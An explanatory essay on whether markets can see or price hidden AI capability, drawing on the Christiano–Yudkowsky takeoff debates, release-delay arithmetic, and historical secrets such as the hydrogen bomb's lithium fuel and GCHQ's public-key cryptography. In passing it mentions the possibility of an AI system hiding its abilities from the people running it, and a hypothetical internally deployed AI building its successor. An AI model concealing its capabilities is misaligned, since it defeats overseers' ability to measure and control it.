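# Hidden AI capability that markets cannot see or price: secret methods, unreleased models and government projects

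## Why competition is expected to use up AI slack, and what that assumes

Slack in AI development is improvement in capability that developers could make with existing means and little money or effort, but that nobody has made yet. An example is a change to the training procedure that a few engineers could make in a month and that would greatly improve a model. Forecasters care about slack because it might pile up. If easy improvements went unused for years and one developer then made them all at once, capability would jump, and everyone else would have little time to respond.

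The main reason to doubt this is economic. Many companies want to profit from cheap improvements, so one of them adopts each improvement soon after it becomes possible, and unused improvements don't accumulate. This is the efficient-market argument, named after the theory in finance that traders compete away any bargain in share prices. It works well for improvements that everyone can see. It is much less clear how it applies to private slack, meaning slack that only one actor or very few know about, or to a capable model that its developer keeps in-house.

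### A slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), gave the argument its best-known form in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He forecast that AI would transform the economy gradually, with world output doubling over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the present doubling time as about 25 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be much faster than present growth.

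He argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one that would bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. Whoever can build the slightly worse one has good reason to build and sell it now rather than wait for something better. By the time the better system arrives, the economy has already absorbed its predecessor, so the remaining change is small.

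Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, yet chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano's answer was that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so simple changes that would have made them far better at both could go unused for a very long time, leaving a great deal of slack. AI developers do select for usefulness. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares the chimpanzee case to a company that designs ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Setting one up would greatly increase sales, and a chief executive who cared about profit would not go years without one.

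In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long expected a sudden takeoff, went through the essay passage by passage, then debated it with Christiano in a written chat. They returned to the subject that November, and Christiano summarized his view in two rules of thumb. If many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, a giant leap would surprise him. If a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will generally be working on it. He said both rules describe what is typical and have exceptions.

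A small but fairly pure case of slack prompted the November conversation. A research group had just published EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. Its predecessor MuZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, learned an internal model of each game from limited information, mainly rewards and the value of positions. EfficientZero also compared the model's prediction of the next state with the state that actually followed, which gave it far more to learn from in every frame. One outside estimate was that an efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames to play as well. Beth Barnes, who joined the conversation, thought the addition was so obvious that she could not see why DeepMind had not already tried it, since people had been talking about it around 2018. A cheap, publicly known improvement had apparently gone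 unused for about three years.

Christiano was not much troubled, because learning an Atari game from two hours of play has almost no commercial value and he doubted that DeepMind had put much effort into it. Yudkowsky asked whether this meant that the research leading to world-changing AI had to be in the profitable mainstream, not in an area as neglected as this one. Christiano agreed that something like that was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He expected anything close to transformative AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021, when he estimated that they still received three or four orders of magnitude less work than semiconductors.

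In a conversation from the same September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to estimate how far DeepMind's Go programs had departed from the earlier trend. By Christiano's figures, Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, and AlphaZero stood some 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is sixteen years of progress in roughly five. After various corrections, he settled on about ten years ahead of the trend, twice his estimate from a little earlier. He still thought the jump happened simply because hardly anyone had invested in computer Go before.

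### Insights that nobody has priced

Yudkowsky accepted that there is always a slightly worse version, but denied that it must have much effect. In a nuclear pile where each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction dies out. At a factor of 1.001 it runs away, though the two piles are built almost identically. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions. A precursor with nineteen of the twenty necessary insights may have almost none of the effect, in which case there is little profit in building it and competitors have no reason to compete over it.

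Yudkowsky also thought that investors look in the wrong place. His analogy was an investor in fast-running animals who can copy whatever works. For nearly all of history, he argued, that investor would have envied falcons and put the money into muscles and tendons. Human brains would have seemed a poor bet, because a great deal of general intelligence has to accumulate before it produces anything faster than a cheetah. Christiano found the analogy hard to follow. He reasonably objected that people who tinker with robots would notice a half-finished general AI if it helped them tinker, well before it could design a better robot by itself. The two disagree mainly about whether it would help much at that stage.

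Yudkowsky made the general point using what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, things that somebody could find out but few people yet know. He read Christiano's forecast as ruling them out. On that reading, no group could spend $1 billion of computing on the key path to general AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky argued that much technical progress has instead come from places where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap", as with the Wright brothers. He accepted that AI might become like chipmaking, with dozens of firms making small improvements in a direction they can all see, but he would not assume this by default. Even in chipmaking, he said, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had an advantage that its competitors lacked.

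Neither of them could settle this in advance. Yudkowsky's examples are inventions that people remember partly because they were sudden, and Christiano complained, with some justification, that Yudkowsky would not name a jump to look for before the final one. Christiano's rules depend on how broadly a field is defined. When the Wright brothers started, many people were working on travelling machines but few on powered aeroplanes. Christiano was also less certain than his argument might suggest. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

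Most of this concerns insights that nobody has had yet, which prices cannot reflect and nobody can be hiding. Secrecy is a different problem, because somebody has already found the improvement or built the model and the rest of the field does not know.

### Four premises

Yudkowsky came close to listing what the efficient-market argument needs. In his summary of Christiano's picture, a wide variety of powerful actors know the path and how profitable it will be, the surrounding industry is capable of acting on the knowledge, and several actors are already investing. With one addition, the premises are these:

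1. Many actors see the slack.
2. They can act on it, which takes chips, staff and access to the relevant systems.
3. They gain by acting.
4. The result shows outside the organisation that acted.

The last assumption is the added one. If only the first three held, competitors would use up the slack, but capability could rise steadily inside a few organizations without outsiders seeing it. Rivals would also be unable to learn what is possible by looking at each other's products, which is one of the main ways they learn it.

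The process described by the second premise can be slow even when the opportunity is easy to see. In 2021, Christiano thought that Nvidia was selling its chips at about ten times cost and that competitors such as Google would reduce its margin, so he had moved money from Nvidia into other semiconductor companies. He told Yudkowsky that he had lost out over the previous year, when those companies gained 50 per cent and Nvidia gained 70 per cent.

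A company may find a better way to train models and keep it secret. Its rivals have the chips and would profit from the method, but they don't know what it is. The company may well be selling products that depend on the method, in which case outsiders can tell that something better exists without knowing what it is. The secret lasts until it leaks or someone else discovers the method independently. On Christiano's view, rediscovery should not take long in a crowded field, where the leading projects have already found the easy improvements. Yudkowsky's account of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, suggests one way it could take longer. He said that the pieces had precedents elsewhere in the field, but only DeepMind knew how to put them together. That kind of skill is harder for a rival to rediscover.

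Internal deployment, which is the use of a model by the organisation that built it, fails on the fourth premise when nobody else has access. The company sees what the model can do, uses it and gains from it, so from the inside there is no slack. But the results stay inside the company, and outsiders keep judging the field by older models. Yudkowsky sketched such a path in 2021, in which DeepMind staff try an AI on a dozen internal experiments, set its successor to work on building AI, and seriously debate whether to alert anyone outside. He meant it as one possibility among many and took care to say it was not his forecast.

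When a developer has measured and announced a capability but not released it, outsiders know it exists but lack access to it, so the second premise fails for them. The third premise fails for the developer, at least for now, if it judges that the harm, liability or lost advantage from release would outweigh the earnings. Competition continues in this case. Rivals now know that the capability is achievable, and that knowledge alone may encourage them to spend more on developing it.

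A government agency may see the slack and be able to use it, yet have no commercial reason to, because it does not lose customers by leaving a capability unused. An intelligence service may even lose a capability by using it openly, because the target then fixes the weakness. So the third premise fails, and usually the fourth does too. The most extreme case Christiano found plausible for AI was one like nuclear weapons, where someone can spend $100 billion for a chance at decisive strategic advantage.

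Suppose people won't or can't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do, and then one day become willing. Christiano conceded in Yudkowsky and Christiano that a hard (sudden) takeoff would then be very likely. This matters here because a decision to withhold AI can keep slack from being used up, and can then end overnight.

### What a market price can contain

In a 1970 review article, Eugene Fama divided the efficient-market hypothesis into three forms, according to what information prices reflect. In the weak form, a share price already reflects past prices, so nobody can beat the market by studying charts. In the semi-strong form, it reflects all public information, which for an AI company would include its accounts, announcements and published model test results. In the strong form, it reflects everything anyone knows, including private knowledge.

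Only the strong form covers a model that a company has told nobody about. The price will reflect such a model only if someone who knows about it trades or tips off someone who will, and securities law restricts trading on material non-public information, meaning information that would matter to an investor and isn't public. Fama treated the strong form more as a benchmark than as a description of real markets. A share price can therefore fail to reflect a secret model at all, simply because traders don't know about it and not because they made a mistake, while the market remains efficient in the other two senses.

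This limits what one can infer about AI from prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied the hypothesis to transformative AI using real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. They argued that the prospect of either explosive growth from aligned AI or extinction from unaligned AI should raise real rates, because both weaken the reason to save. Real rates were low, so they concluded that markets were rejecting timelines of ten years or less. If markets are efficient only in the semi-strong sense, that conclusion reflects only public information. Low rates would be evidence against a breakthrough that one laboratory had already made and kept secret only if the strong form held.

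Yudkowsky had a different objection to market reasoning, which was that markets react late even to public information. In September 2021 share prices were dipping over the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, which he had been reading about for several weeks, and he thought markets had been just as late over Covid. Financial markets have many more participants than the AI industry and far lower barriers to entry, so he asked why, if even they react late, wise investment should make the economic effect of AI early and smooth. The Evergrande example proved weak. Christiano put the fall at 1.5 per cent over a few days, after a drift of 2.5 per cent over two weeks. Yudkowsky accepted that a move of about 2 per cent is close to noise, but held to his point about the wider swings around Evergrande itself. The case for hidden capability does not depend on slow traders, because even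 traders who react instantly cannot price what they have no way of knowing.

### Pace and delay

The research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This gives a scale for estimating the size of a hidden lead. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best models' scores had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That estimate is based on models with known results, so applying it to what companies have in-house assumes that the best private models improve at the same rate.

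Call the time between a model's first use or measurement inside its developer and its availability to outsiders the release delay. The hidden gap is the difference, at a given moment, between the best capability that exists and the best that outsiders can use or observe. When progress is steady,

hidden gap = pace × release delay.

At 15 points a year, a delay of four months leaves outsiders 15 × 4/12 = 5 points behind. If the delay never changes, they stay 5 points behind, and the curve they see is the true curve shifted four months to the right, with the same shape. Someone who plots public releases therefore cannot tell from the shape of the line whether the delay is four months or two years.

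A change in the delay distorts what outsiders see. Suppose the delay grows from four months to eight over a year in which capability rises by 15 points. The gap widens by 5 points, so outsiders see a gain of 10, and the field seems to them to be slowing down. If releases stop altogether, the delay grows by a month every month and publicly visible capability stops rising.

A jump happens only if the delay lengthens and then ends. The table shows a single developer that normally releases its models after four months and whose best model is set at an arbitrary 100 points. In the last two columns, the developer withholds everything for a year and then returns to its usual schedule.

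| Month | Best that exists | Outsiders see, constant delay | Outsiders see, with withholding | Hidden gap, with withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 5 |
| 6 | 107.5 | 102.5 | 95 | 12.5 |
| 12, before release | 115 | 110 | 95 | 20 |
| 12, after release | 115 | 110 | 110 | 5 |

Twelve months of withholding show outsiders 15 points at once. If the developer released its very newest model instead, they would see 20.

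Whether this counts as a discontinuity, a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted, depends on which trend is used. The 110 points in the last row lie exactly on the line an observer would have drawn at month 0. Someone who trusted that line would get the level they expected, though late and all in one day. The jump would shock someone who had taken the flat year for a plateau. To land above the old line, the developer would have to make the delay shorter than it was before, or private progress would have to have sped up out of public view. That could happen if a company's unreleased model were speeding up its research. At 30 points a year, the usual four-month delay would hide 10 points instead of 5.

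The table assumes one developer, or several that all withhold together. Suppose instead that a competitor runs three months behind the leader and keeps releasing each model four months after finishing it. Outsiders are then never more than seven months, or 8.75 points, behind the best existing model, however long the leader holds back. The leader's release can't reveal a larger gap than that. Competition therefore limits the hidden gap even though the leader's model stays secret, and the limit is lower when the race is closer.

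In all of these examples, the private column rises by the same 1.25 points every month, and only the outsiders' column jumps. Yudkowsky used the nuclear pile to argue that the private column can jump too, because capability itself can cross a threshold and then grow rapidly. The two kinds of jump were briefly confused in the 2021 chat. Yudkowsky said that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, had suddenly come into existence at a surprisingly high level. Christiano answered that such models improve continuously as developers scale them up. Yudkowsky then explained that he was comparing Codex with coding assistants already deployed, not with OpenAI's earlier internal prototypes. Both can be right, since a model can improve continuously inside a laboratory and still be a sudden advance on deployed products. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly "with step sizes determined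 by arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

AI's effects can jump even when neither column does. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about a benchmark, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, though the rate of progress is the same throughout.

Progress that looks sudden only to outsiders can still do harm. Competitors, regulators and network defenders prepare for the models they know about, so if a developer withholds a model for a year and then releases it, these groups must deal with a year's progress at once. Finding out afterwards whether capability itself jumped, or only outsiders' knowledge of it, would require the developer's own dated measurements from before the release. Even those could mislead if an AI system hid its abilities from the people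 running it, a possibility that worries Yudkowsky.

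## The atomic and hydrogen bombs: a state secret that share prices partly revealed

Christiano used nuclear weapons as his extreme case for AI. The United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War through the Manhattan Project, which had no prospect of revenue. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, quotes a cost of about $26 billion in 2014 dollars. Some 90 per cent of the money went on factories and nuclear material.

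The United States first tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later, a surprisingly short release delay. Until the test, the project was hiding an effort to build a bomb, since no working bomb existed yet. An outsider in 1944 would have been right to think that the best explosives in existence were only a little stronger than TNT.

### Seven thousand years of progress at once

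AI Impacts measured the jump with the relative effectiveness factor, which is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match the explosion from one kilogram of another explosive. The group collected figures for explosives from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene, the strongest before the bomb, and assumed that the factor grew by the same percentage every year. On that trend, matching Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, would have taken about 7,000 more years.

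Chemical explosives had become three or four times as powerful in about eleven centuries, or roughly three times per thousand years. According to Grace (2015), *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody in 1940 had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT, while the best of 1945 was 4,500 times as effective. That is a gain of more than 2,000 times, or about seven threefold gains, which would have taken roughly 7,000 years at the earlier rate. Assuming straight-line growth instead, or ignoring early gunpowder, still gives over 3,000 years.

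The data came from an online timeline and Wikipedia. AI Impacts (2015) warns that its collection of cases probably contains many minor errors, but these hardly matter with a gap this large. The group also chose trends that it thought might contain large jumps, so the collection can't show how common such jumps are.

Secrecy had very little to do with the jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace points out that nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between. She also argues that a feeble first version was not really possible, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to start. A reader objected that very weak nuclear weapons can exist, and that the United States later built one with a yield of about ten tons of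 TNT. Another replied that this weapon still looks much more like other nuclear weapons when measured on power by weight, the measure that jumped.

Even if the project had published everything as it went along, the first bomb would still have been thousands of times as powerful as TNT. Grace adds that if the power of bombs had instead grown gradually from the discovery of fission in 1938, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Secrecy left most people unprepared for the jump.

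There was also no backlog of cheap, unused improvements. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before the bomb even physicists generally thought it impossible, so nobody had considered the investment and turned it down. Once governments took the idea seriously, they thought it worth a significant share of national output. This fits the efficient-market argument better than one might expect, with a state at war in place of a profit-seeking company.

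The jump also shrinks or disappears when measured by cost per ton of explosive power. AI Impacts estimates that an extra bomb in the mid-1940s cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, against roughly $10,500 for TNT itself. Including the cost of developing the bomb raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000. The comparison is shaky because the TNT price covers only the filling of a bomb, while the nuclear price covers much more, but it gives no sign of a sudden drop in the cost of explosive power. AI Impacts suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hardest for improvements there.

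Christiano took a similar view of the costs in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. He thought the physical case for a jump was much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, so gradualism makes no strong prediction about them. He also guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be decisive, and that any other technology would need a longer one. The United States had a lead of almost exactly four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Several readers doubted that this lead was decisive in practice, because America had fewer than a hundred bombs as late as 1948 and only slow bombers to carry them.

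One of those readers argued that wartime governments had backed many kinds of superweapon, and that the most valuable secret was which of them would work. In August 1945 the whole world learned that the atomic bomb worked. After that, Soviet scientists knew their effort would not be wasted, and Soviet spies helped them with much of what they still needed to know.

### Alchian's memorandum

The public knew that the United States was developing a hydrogen bomb, but not what fuel it would use. The first test of the principle had taken place in November 1952.

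Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. He and his fellow economists wanted to know what the essential metal was, but RAND's physicists and engineers, who knew or could guess, refused to tell them. Alchian looked up the makers of the candidate metals in a government yearbook and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's had risen sharply. He circulated a memorandum titled "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days RAND told him to withdraw it. Daniel Benjamin, who edited Alchian's *Choice and Cost under Uncertainty* (2006), reports that the authorities confiscated the manuscript and all copies and, as far as anyone can tell, destroyed them.

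Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, rebuilt the study from old newspapers. He used Castle Bravo as the event. This was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel, held on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was far more powerful than the bomb's designers expected, and the test led to hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

Newhard listed the producers of each candidate metal and kept four whose shares might plausibly respond. He left out Westinghouse, DuPont and Monsanto because they were so large and varied that no single metal would move their shares. For lithium he followed Alchian in using only the Lithium Corporation, though two other listed companies also produced it. The first column of returns below comes from his closing prices.

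| Company | Metal | 31 Dec 1953 to 26 Feb 1954 | March 1954 | All of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corp. of America | Lithium | +73% | +28% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corp. | Beryllium | +10% | −5% | +64% |
| American Smelting and Refining | Thallium | +2% | +15% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | −12% | +20% | +62% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | – | +5% | +2% | +43% |

The share price barely moved on the day of the test. On 2 March the *New York Times* reported the explosion of an "atomic device" but could not say which type, and for another week and a half the press expected the hydrogen bomb to come later in the series. The price rose gradually from $8.875 to $11 in that time. On 14 March the paper reported that the United States had set off its most powerful hydrogen blast yet, and by 23 March the share stood at $13.125, 48 per cent above its level before the test. It then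 fell slightly, but by the end of the year it had reached $28.75.

These prices don't fit Alchian's memory. He recalled a rise from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December, followed by his memorandum in January. The share had touched $3.50 in September and ended the year at $5.125, slightly below where it started. It first passed $13 three weeks after the test. Alchian may have written in January, after a much smaller rise than he remembered, or in the spring, when the newspapers were full of the explosion, which would be much less impressive. Nobody can settle this without the memorandum.

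### Secret, chance or ordinary news?

Newhard treats the early rise as a sign that inside information was spreading, and the later rise as investors gradually pricing in the secret. The first interpretation has some support, because the test came twelve years before the court ruling he cites against insider trading, so people who knew about the bomb were freer to buy the shares than they would be today.

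His own timeline, however, includes a good deal of public news. *Popular Science* had called lithium "the H Bomb metal" in 1952, though it admitted it was speculating. On 28 January 1954, more than a month before the test, the *Wall Street Journal* described lithium as the key to a new, top-secret hydrogen bomb that was simpler, cheaper and easier to transport. It named the three companies that produced the metal, including the Lithium Corporation, whose shares rose 49 per cent that month. Newhard doubts that readers could have known which fuel a particular test would use. He is probably right, but investors only needed to believe that the government would be buying lithium.

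The company was also doing well for ordinary, or at least seemingly ordinary, reasons. On 30 November 1953 it reported profits of $113,071 for nine months, against $16,446 a year before. Makers of grease, ceramics and air conditioning wanted more lithium than the industry could supply. The other three companies in the comparison show how shares in general and obscure metals were doing, but they cannot distinguish the effect of the bomb's need for lithium from that of commercial demand.

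Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, put the rise of late 1953 through a formal event study, which compares a share's returns with those one would normally expect. He took January to July 1953 as the normal period and added up the unexpected, or abnormal, returns from August to December. If a normal week's noise has standard deviation σ, the noise in a sum over *n* weeks is about σ√*n*, so the test statistic is

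t = (sum of abnormal returns) / (σ√n).

By chance alone, t falls outside the range from −2 to 2 about one time in twenty.

The simplest test uses the average return in the normal period as the expected return. By that test, the Lithium Corporation's rise became significant in mid-November and stayed so, with a short break, into mid-December. It became significant before the earnings report, which is consistent with informed buying. But the result is fragile. It is no longer significant at the usual threshold if the normal period ends in June instead of July. With an adjustment for movements in the Dow, only one week is significant in the weekly data, although the daily data still show a significant rise for much of late November and early December. When Struby added April to December 1954 to the normal period, the rise was generally insignificant until the end of March 1954.

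This last test may be too harsh. The share was swinging widely in 1954, quite possibly because of the bomb, and counting those swings as normal makes almost any earlier rise look small. Struby acknowledges this and adds that a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that nothing happened. But other factors make the evidence look stronger than it is. With four metals to choose from, a guess would be right one time in four, and the share price of a small, thinly traded company is the most likely to rise dramatically by chance. People also retell the story, and reconstructed it sixty years later, because Alchian picked the right metal and not, for example, beryllium.

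It seems that the price gave Alchian a useful clue and that much of it was already in the newspapers. The case is therefore weak evidence for the strong form of market efficiency, in which prices reflect even what only insiders know. The investors were right about the company, whose sales doubled in 1955 and nearly doubled again in 1956. By 1961, more than half of all lithium production was going to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme.

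RAND may not have protected much by suppressing the study, because the Soviet Union already knew about lithium fuel. Soviet scientists had proposed it in 1948, and in August 1953 the Soviet Union had tested a bomb that used it.

### Which secrets need a supplier

A secret project can affect share prices without insider trading if it has to buy something. The Atomic Energy Commission needed large amounts of lithium, which only a few companies could sell. One of them was small and made little else, so a government order could transform its business. In April 1954 a sales executive at Foote Mineral, another lithium producer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that his firm was best placed to supply the government if it wanted the metal, and added, "You can draw any conclusion you wish from that." Suppliers have reasons to talk about their prospects even when their customers would prefer that they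 didn't.

The clue was also narrow. Alchian already knew that the bomb existed and had a short list of possible metals. The share price helped him choose from the list, but he could not have learned from it how to build the weapon.

Large AI projects buy chips, electricity and buildings, much of it from companies with listed shares or public accounts. A big order may show up in a supplier's forecasts before the developer has announced anything. But chips are a poorer clue than lithium was, because nearly every developer buys similar ones, often from Nvidia. Higher sales at Nvidia suggest that somebody is building more capacity, but don't show who or what for. Newhard left DuPont out of his comparison for much the same reason. Power and buildings are easier to connect with one project because they are tied to a specific site. A contractor or local utility that depends on a single data centre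 is in a similar position to the Lithium Corporation, though its shares may not be traded. These purchases indicate a project's size but reveal almost nothing about what its models can do.

A better training method that ten people know needs no new supplier. They can write the code on computers they already have and test it on chips the company bought for other work, so the extra resource they need is mostly their own time. If the method lets the company train an equally good model with fewer chips, the company might even order fewer, and investors might mistake that for a loss of ambition. Investors would have the same difficulty detecting a government AI programme that runs on existing machines.

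A finished model can also be copied without a new factory. One reader of Christiano's essay observed that the United States had the atomic bomb in 1945 but could not mass-produce it until after 1950, whereas anyone who has written a program can copy it almost at once. Running many copies takes chips and power, but from outside the data centre this looks like any other computing.

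## Public-key cryptography: a secret method that outsiders found again

In the early 1970s, three employees of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented what became known as public-key cryptography. According to *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999), one of them, Clifford Cocks, worked out the first practical version in about half an hour. GCHQ bought nothing that could have alerted an investor. American researchers who knew nothing of the work found the same methods within a few years, so we can estimate how long the methods stayed secret.

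### A padlock that anyone can close

An ordinary cipher uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, so the sender and receiver must both have a copy before they can communicate. If each pair of people in a network of *n* has its own key, the network needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys. Diffie points out in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (1988) that this means about 5,000 keys for a hundred people and half a million for a thousand. Armed forces used couriers to deliver the keys.

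Public-key cryptography gives each person two keys, one that only encrypts and one that only decrypts. Bob can print his encrypting key in a directory, because nobody can feasibly work out the decrypting key from it. *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares this to post offices everywhere stocking Bob's open padlocks. Alice can use one to lock a message in a box, but only Bob has the key to open it.

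The mathematical padlock is a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. Martin Hellman, one of the American inventors, gives a small example in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002). Bob picks the primes 5 and 11 and publishes their product, 55, along with the number 7. To send the message "2", Alice raises 2 to the power 7, which is 128, and sends the remainder after dividing by 55, which is 18. Bob raises 18 to the power 23, takes the remainder again and gets back 2. He used his primes to find 23. He needed a number that, when multiplied by 7, gives one more than a multiple of (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, and 7 × 23 is 161. An eavesdropper would have to factor 55 to find it. That is easy, but factoring the product of two hundred-digit primes was hopeless with the tools of the 1970s.

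A related method, key exchange, lets two strangers agree on a secret number over an open line. They publicly choose a base *x* and a large modulus *q*. Alice picks a secret number *a* and sends Bob the remainder of *x*ᵃ after division by *q*, and Bob does the same with his own secret *b*. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret and divides by *q* again, so both get the same remainder, that of *x*ᵃᵇ. They can use this number as the key for an ordinary cipher.

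### Two sets of inventors

In 1969 the British military asked James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, to look into the cost of distributing keys. Like everyone else, he assumed the two sides had to share a secret. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that a wartime Bell Telephone report changed his mind. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that an eavesdropper would hear only the noise. One night, Ellis proved in a few minutes that something similar was possible for ordinary encrypted messages. His proof relied on look-up tables too large to build, and he left it to better mathematicians to find a practical version.

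They searched for more than three years without success. Cocks, who had just studied number theory, joined GCHQ in September 1973 and heard about the problem about six weeks later. He described the factoring method in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). His school friend Malcolm Williamson, also new to GCHQ, tried to find a flaw in it, failed, and found a different solution, which he later simplified into key exchange.

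In the autumn of 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a term paper on how strangers could agree on a key over an open line. His teacher could not understand the proposal, so Merkle dropped the course and carried on alone. Whitfield Diffie, who was working with Hellman at Stanford, reached the general idea of public keys in 1975. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) presented that idea together with key exchange. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT read the paper that autumn and by the following spring had found the factoring method, now called RSA after their initials. Cocks learned of their discovery from *Scientific American*.

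The dates below come from Ellis, Diffie and Cocks (2008), in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*.

| Step | In secret at GCHQ | In the open | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General idea | Ellis, report of January 1970 | Diffie, May 1975 | 5 years 4 months |
| Factoring method | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, spring 1977 | about 3½ years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Hellman, May 1976 | about 1½ years |
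| Publication | December 1997 | November 1976 and February 1978 | about 20 years |

GCHQ's date for key exchange has the weakest support. Williamson wrote up the method only in August 1976, three months after Hellman had found it, so the claim that GCHQ was first depends on the memories of its staff. Ellis insisted that Williamson had thought of it much earlier. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

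### Why GCHQ made little use of it

GCHQ wanted a cheaper way to distribute keys, but public-key cryptography did not yet offer one. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says the method would have needed special-purpose hardware and still been very slow. He thinks the agency was right to decide against it at the time.

GCHQ also worried about authentication. A padlock labelled "Bob" protects Alice only if it really is Bob's. An eavesdropper who substitutes his own padlock can open the box, read the message, relock the box with Bob's padlock and send it on. Diffie had been looking for a digital signature from the start, and realised that public keys could provide one. If Bob encrypts a message with his secret key, anyone can use his public key to confirm that only he could have produced it. Cocks credits the first Diffie and Hellman paper with showing Ellis how to solve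 the authentication problem.

GCHQ's managers ruled out a patent because it would have revealed the method, and because they doubted that anyone could patent an algorithm. When Diffie and Hellman applied for one in 1976, Williamson wanted to go public and block them, but his superiors refused. Singh reports that they were starting to regret the refusal by the early 1980s.

The discovery was therefore hardly slack in 1973, because nobody could have used it cheaply with existing means. GCHQ knew about the method years before outsiders did, but this barely put it ahead of them in what it could do. Falling computing costs eventually made the method affordable, but by then it was public knowledge. Hellman estimated that these costs fell by a factor of about 100,000 over the next quarter of a century.

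Commercial use took time even then. Hellman and his colleagues expected strong demand within five to ten years, but it took about twice as long. In 1979 Sandia National Laboratories built a circuit board for the factoring method, intended for sensors that would monitor nuclear tests. In 1983 the NSA, the American counterpart of GCHQ, had fewer than 10,000 of its latest secure telephones, which cost $12,000 or more each, and their users were already overloading the centre that issued keys. Its next model, which used public-key methods, cost about $3,000 and began to arrive in November 1987. Web browsers created a mass market in the 1990s, and RSA Data Security, which the three MIT inventors had founded, sold for $200 million in 1996. That price reflected the public version of the method, but no price could have reflected GCHQ's version, because GCHQ had no shares and sold no product based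 on it.

GCHQ's publication of its papers in December 1997 raised the reputations of three people but caused no other sudden change, because outsiders already had the methods and by then knew far more about how to use them safely. Merkle and Hellman had devised another public-key system in the 1970s, which Shamir broke in 1982. Mathematicians had also become much better at factoring, and successive printings of the MIT report raised the recommended length of each prime from 40 digits to 50 and then 100. A small closed group would probably have learned this more slowly. Diffie had heard a rumour about the British work by 1982 and went to Cheltenham to ask Ellis about it, but Ellis would say only that "you people did much more with it than we did".

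### An attack that stayed secret for longer

At about the same time, IBM secretly knew of a powerful attack on ciphers, differential cryptanalysis, and this knowledge was useful immediately. Around 1974, IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to resist the attack. DES was an ordinary single-key cipher, and the US government adopted it in 1977.

DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds, combining it with parts of the key in each one. The combining step compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ, an operation written ⊕. The attacker has two messages encrypted with the same unknown key *k* and follows the difference between them. Since

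(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*,

the key cancels out. The results then go through look-up tables, where some differences going in make particular differences coming out unusually likely. An attacker who can predict the differences through nearly all the rounds can work backwards to bits of the key. IBM's designers chose tables in which no difference going in would lead to the same non-zero difference coming out more than 8 times in 32. They also arranged the cipher so that an attacker would have to get through many tables, with the odds multiplying against him at each one.

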